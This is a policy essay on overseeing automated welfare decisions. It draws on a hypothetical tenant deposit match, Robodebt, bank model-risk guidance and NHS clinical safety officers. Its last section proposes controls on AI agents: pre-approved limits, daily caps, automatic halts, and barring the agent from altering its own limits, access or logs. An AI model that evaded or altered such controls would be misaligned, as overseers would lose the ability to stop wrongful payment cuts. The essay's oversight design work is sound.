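If a board must approve every release, the match waits ten weeks behind changes to letters and screens. The board asks for a trial run, in which the software lists the people whose payments it would stop but doesn't stop any. The board's reviewers, who are lawyers and software testers, compare 400 of the listed files with the register and find that the deposit account has closed in every one, as the rule requires. They approve the release, and the same 1,200 tenants lose their payments two months later than under the first arrangement.

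If the agency divides powers by type of act, the overseer must sign this release because the release can stop payments. After the trial run, the overseer picks 400 names at random, and three experienced caseworkers contact the tenants, which takes nearly three weeks at 45 minutes a case. They find that 48 of the tenants (12%) still live at the address, so the true figure for the whole list is probably between 9% and 15%. In 36 of the 48 cases, the building had been sold.

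Programmers spend two weeks adding a search for a new deposit in the tenant's name, then repeat the trial run. The list falls to 9,100 people, including 300 who are still there by mistake. The agency starts in stages, first with 200 people picked at random, and the caseworkers contact all of them before the next payment date.

Both sides have agreed in writing to halt the process if more than 10 of the 200 are wrong. Even if the repair works as expected, there is about a 7% chance of a halt. If the repair has failed and 12% are still wrong, a halt is almost certain. The caseworkers find seven errors and leave those payments unchanged, and the agency applies the match to everyone else two weeks later.

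| | Operations holds everything | A board approves every release | Powers divided by type of act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stops | Week 2 | Week 10 | Week 6 for 200 people, week 8 for the rest |
| Wrong stops that take effect | 1,200 | 1,200 | About 290 |
| Extra payments to people who had moved | None | $7.0 million | $5.2 million |

The bottom row shows how much more the agency pays out because of the delay than it would if operations acted alone. The agency might recover some of that money. The trial run and sample account for $3.5 million of the $5.2 million. They prevent 900 wrong stops at about $3,900 each, roughly what a tenant would lose in ten months.

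The staged start costs another $1.7 million and prevents only seven wrong stops if the repair works. It mainly protects against a failed repair, so an agency short of time should shorten the staged start before it cuts the sample.

The board could have found the fault just as well if it had employed former caseworkers and told them to contact tenants. It would still have had to read the other 239 releases. A good operations manager could also have run the same tests without an overseer, but the first arrangement depends on her choosing to run them.

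### Either side may stop, both must agree to restart

When powers are divided, either the operational unit or the overseer can halt the deposit match on its own, but both must agree to restart it. In Robodebt, an overseer with a say in the 2017 restart could have asked for evidence that income averaging had improved.

Either side may halt the deposit match, but both must agree to restart it. This rule suits the match because halting it leaves people's payments in place. Halting the monthly payment run would stop payments, so the agency should reverse the rule there, requiring both sides to agree to a halt and letting either restart the run.

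Making it hard to restart a process can also discourage people from stopping it. A manager with a small doubt may keep quiet if she expects weeks of argument before the match runs again. The agency could therefore let either side call a pause of two working days, which ends automatically unless one of them makes it a full stop.

The two sides also need a way to resolve deadlocks. If they still disagree after ten working days, the head of the agency could decide and publish both the reasons and the overseer's objection. This weakens the overseer's veto, because the head may care more about the savings than about the errors. But without a deadline, an overseer who is never blamed for delay could block a sound process indefinitely.

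Before an agency launches an automated system, it should plan how to repair the damage from large-scale errors, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide written with Australia's privacy regulator and Attorney-General's Department, recommends. The options include suspending decisions, remaking them one by one, and waiving debts for everyone affected. The advice on errors doesn't specify who may order a suspension, so each agency has to decide that itself.

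The guide also recommends having trained officers ready to decide cases by hand. In the deposit example, while the match is off, they could keep reviewing tenants who report a move. After a halt, someone should read the next night's log to make sure the software has stopped.

### Where the divided arrangement could still fail

Operations could avoid the second signature by describing the deposit match as a routine update to a data source. The overseer therefore needs to see a list of every release, including minor ones, and be able to reclassify any of them. Any change that could cause someone to receive less money, or receive it later, should require both signatures.

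A change in the law can make automated decisions unlawful without any new software release, as happened when an amendment made the Targeted Compliance Framework's cancellations unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends labelling each coded rule with the section of the law it comes from, so that staff can find the affected rules when Parliament amends that section. He also recommends alerting decision-makers when a policy has changed and switching off the affected part of the system until programmers can update it. Together, these steps could have stopped the unlawful cancellations from the day the amendment took effect.

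The guide recommends including call-centre and other front-line staff in project teams, testing the system after every modification, and actively involving the policy owner in the test cases. But its checklist isn't mandatory, and an agency could complete it by having one hurried manager answer every item. The overseer would do better to ask for the test cases, including the ones that failed.

The sample of tenants can mislead too. Some of the 400 won't answer the phone, perhaps because they work nights or are in hospital. If the caseworkers count these tenants as having moved out, they will underestimate the error rate, so they should report these cases separately and visit some of them. People the agency can't easily reach are also less likely to object after a wrongful stop.

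Logs can settle many disputes about what happened if those involved can't change them. The guide advises agencies to prevent users from altering the audit trail and to match each user's access to their legal authority. Agencies should also log changes to access rights, because someone who can grant herself a second role could sign in both roles.

Two signatures may provide no more of a check than one if both signers answer to the same person or team, as allegedly happened with DOGE at the Social Security Administration.

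### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have a similar problem with the statistical models they use, such as those that estimate how many borrowers will default. The people who build a model or profit from it shouldn't be the only ones to judge it. In its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve called for "effective challenge" of such models and said it depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence.

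On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. According to its full text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, people who challenge a model need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

These requirements help explain the failures described so far. The board that approved the deposit match had independence and standing, but its reviewers lacked expertise. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who warned about Robodebt, had the expertise but no standing. Neither could have provided an effective challenge alone, though they might have together.

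Under the new guidance, the quality of a review matters more than the reviewers' place in the organisation. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a consultancy's comparison of the old and new versions, also finds less emphasis on strict organisational independence in the new one.

That change may suit banks better than benefits agencies. A bank that underestimates defaults loses its own money, so its managers have some reason to want accurate estimates. A benefits agency's errors can save it money, so its reviewers need more protection from the people they review.

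Under the guidance, banks normally validate a model before using it, but an urgent business need may justify using it earlier. The bank should then tell the affected people inside the bank about the model's limitations, and may restrict its use or monitor it more closely. A benefits agency could usefully do the same when a disaster or a sudden change in the law leaves no time for a full review. It might, for example, let new software approve payments immediately but not refuse any until the review is complete.

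Effective challenge has less evidence behind it than its long use might suggest. The regulators say the revision reflects 15 years of supervisory experience, but the guidance contains no figures on how often challengers changed a model or prevented a loss. Regulators also won't criticize banks just for failing to follow the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

The definition of a model also leaves out software that only applies fixed rules, so it would exclude the deposit match and Robodebt's averaging. Both can do serious harm without using a statistical theory. An agency that adopts the bank approach should therefore apply it to any software that can reduce a payment.

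### Clinical safety officers in English health care

In England's National Health Service (NHS), people who know the work sign off health software as safe. Two national standards require both the manufacturers of this software and the organisations that use it to assess the risks to patients. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes the clinical safety officer, who reviews these risks, makes sure that someone manages them before launch, and signs off the system as clinically safe to use. The officer must be a registered health or care professional, such as a doctor, nurse or social worker.

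A hospital has to assess software in its own setting, even if the manufacturer has already assessed it, because the same software may be safe in one ward and dangerous in another. It has to repeat the assessment when it updates the software or takes it out of use. A benefits agency might similarly find that a data match works for long-term tenants but not for people in temporary housing.

The safety officer's knowledge helps only if the officer has time to use it. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. They received data on 14,747 deployments, counting a technology once for each organisation using it. Among the deployments with assurance data, only 17.3% had documents showing that both the manufacturer and the user had assessed the risks. About 70%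 had neither document.

When a document is missing, the organisation can't show that anyone checked the system, though the system may still be safe. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* summarises a 2026 follow-up on the officers' workload. NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, averaged 1.3 full-time equivalent safety officers each, and the regional boards that plan and fund care averaged 0.4. Written replies suggested that these figures overstated the time available, since most officers also had other duties.

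The average trust in the first study had about 107 deployments, so each full-time officer would be responsible for roughly 80. With 220 working days in a year, the officer would have fewer than three days for each deployment. Eleven organisations made safety part of a senior leader's job, which gives the officer standing but probably even less time.

Nobody monitors compliance centrally either. Oskrochi and colleagues describe the standards as legal requirements, but NHS England says organisations currently need only "have regard to" them. Newer powers could make compliance with future versions compulsory. Participants in 11 focus groups in 2025 wanted the standards to stay mandatory and considered enforcement too weak.

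From 29 June to 11 September 2026, NHS England consulted on whether experienced people without professional registration should be able to become safety officers, and whether officers need protected time. Opening the job to more people could ease the shortage, but protected time seems more urgent given the workload figures. A benefits agency that appoints a "casework safety officer" should therefore decide how many releases she can review before it gives her the power to sign them.

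### Moving caseworkers into oversight

Caseworkers are often well placed to notice that a tool is unsuitable, but they usually have little authority over how the agency uses it. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology and a group of benefits advocates, argues that oversight requires the power to change, suspend or end a system's use. It recommends that agencies consult caseworkers, developers and benefit recipients from the first discussion of a tool until its retirement.

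If caseworkers keep correcting results for people with the same condition, as they might have done for motor neurone disease in Australia, senior staff should fix the software. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also recommend investigating any sudden fall in the override rate. The software may have improved, or a new manager may have told staff to stop overriding it.

An agency can give experienced caseworkers more authority by moving them temporarily into the oversight body. A body with 12 staff might have six permanent lawyers and analysts and six caseworkers on two-year postings, with three caseworkers replaced each year. The permanent staff would remember earlier failures, and the newly arrived caseworkers would know what is happening in the offices now. The agency should revisit the two-year term, since it may be too short for caseworkers to learn how the software works.

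A caseworker who will return to her old manager may hesitate to block his release. The overseer should therefore write her performance reviews during the posting, and she should return to a different office. For the first year, she should stay away from any system she helped design. The studies of turnover discussed earlier suggest replacing a few people at a time, because replacing half the team at once would lose too much knowledge.

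The caseworkers who test the deposit match should work for the overseer during those three weeks, even if they normally work in operations. They should also see the software's result only after deciding for themselves whether a tenant has moved. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite research in which a wrong result swayed people less if they had made their own judgement first.

The overseer shouldn't report to the head of operations. Parliament or the finance ministry could give it a separate budget covering several years, with an agreed increase if the number of cases or of software releases that cut payments grows. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban similarly want review staff to grow with the caseload. If an agency can't review decisions in time, they suggest it consider presuming in the claimant's favour.

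An overseer who signs releases takes part in running the system, so someone else has to audit those signatures. Internal auditors could sample releases and check whether the overseer read the test results and followed up on doubts.

People who receive the benefit could provide another check. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban propose that any oversight body recipients can join should have the power either to approve uses of AI or to demand information from agencies and contractors. They also want the agency to pay recipients who join and explain technical documents to them. A tenants' group might have mentioned building sales before anyone wrote the deposit rule.

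Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that little research exists on what good oversight looks like in practice. Their advice draws on related studies, a workshop and experience of challenging harmful systems. It explains what goes wrong for claimants better than what each safeguard would cost, and agencies should test it in their own trials.

### When AI agents act faster than a board can meet

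A person can't approve every step taken by an AI agent that stops ten payments a minute. At that rate, the agent would get through all 10,000 payments in under 17 hours, while the caseworkers' sample alone takes nearly three weeks.

Official guidance on AI is still incomplete. The Federal Reserve excluded generative and agentic AI from its 2026 guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to rely on their own risk management for them. NHS England says its current standards don't adequately cover AI, and its consultation asked whether the accompanying guidance should cover it. Rystrøm and colleagues advise watching and interrupting AI agents, but leave each agency to decide who may do so and when.

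The overseer can approve the agent's limits in advance and leave individual actions within them to operations. An agent working on the deposit match might be allowed to search the register, write to tenants and propose stops, but not to carry out the stops. A separate payment system would accept at most 50 proposed stops a day. If 12% were wrong, the errors would affect about six people a day until someone noticed, compared with 1,200 in less than a day without the limit.

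At 50 a day, the full list would take 200 working days, so the agency would want to raise the daily limit as checks found no problems. Operations could lower the limit alone, but raising it would require both signatures. The payment system would also automatically halt new stops if the error rate in the caseworkers' daily sample exceeded the agreed limit. The agent must not be able to change these limits, its own access or the logs.

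A halt is harder to resolve with an agent than with a fixed rule. Programmers can correct the deposit rule and run it again on the same cases, but an agent may take different steps the second time, so one successful rerun is weaker evidence that the problem is fixed. Before agreeing to a restart, both sides should see the results of many repeated tests, including tests on the cases that went wrong.

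The supplier may also change the underlying model when the agency has released nothing new. The agency's contract should require notice of such changes and let the agency keep the old version while it tests the new one. If the supplier won't agree, the agency can at least run a fixed set of test cases every day and, if the results change, suspend the agent's power to propose stops.

Daily limits work poorly for actions that the agency can't undo. The agency can resume a stopped payment and pay the arrears, but it can't take back an email telling an employer that a worker is under investigation. A person with time to read the case should approve each message of that kind, even if the agent has to wait.
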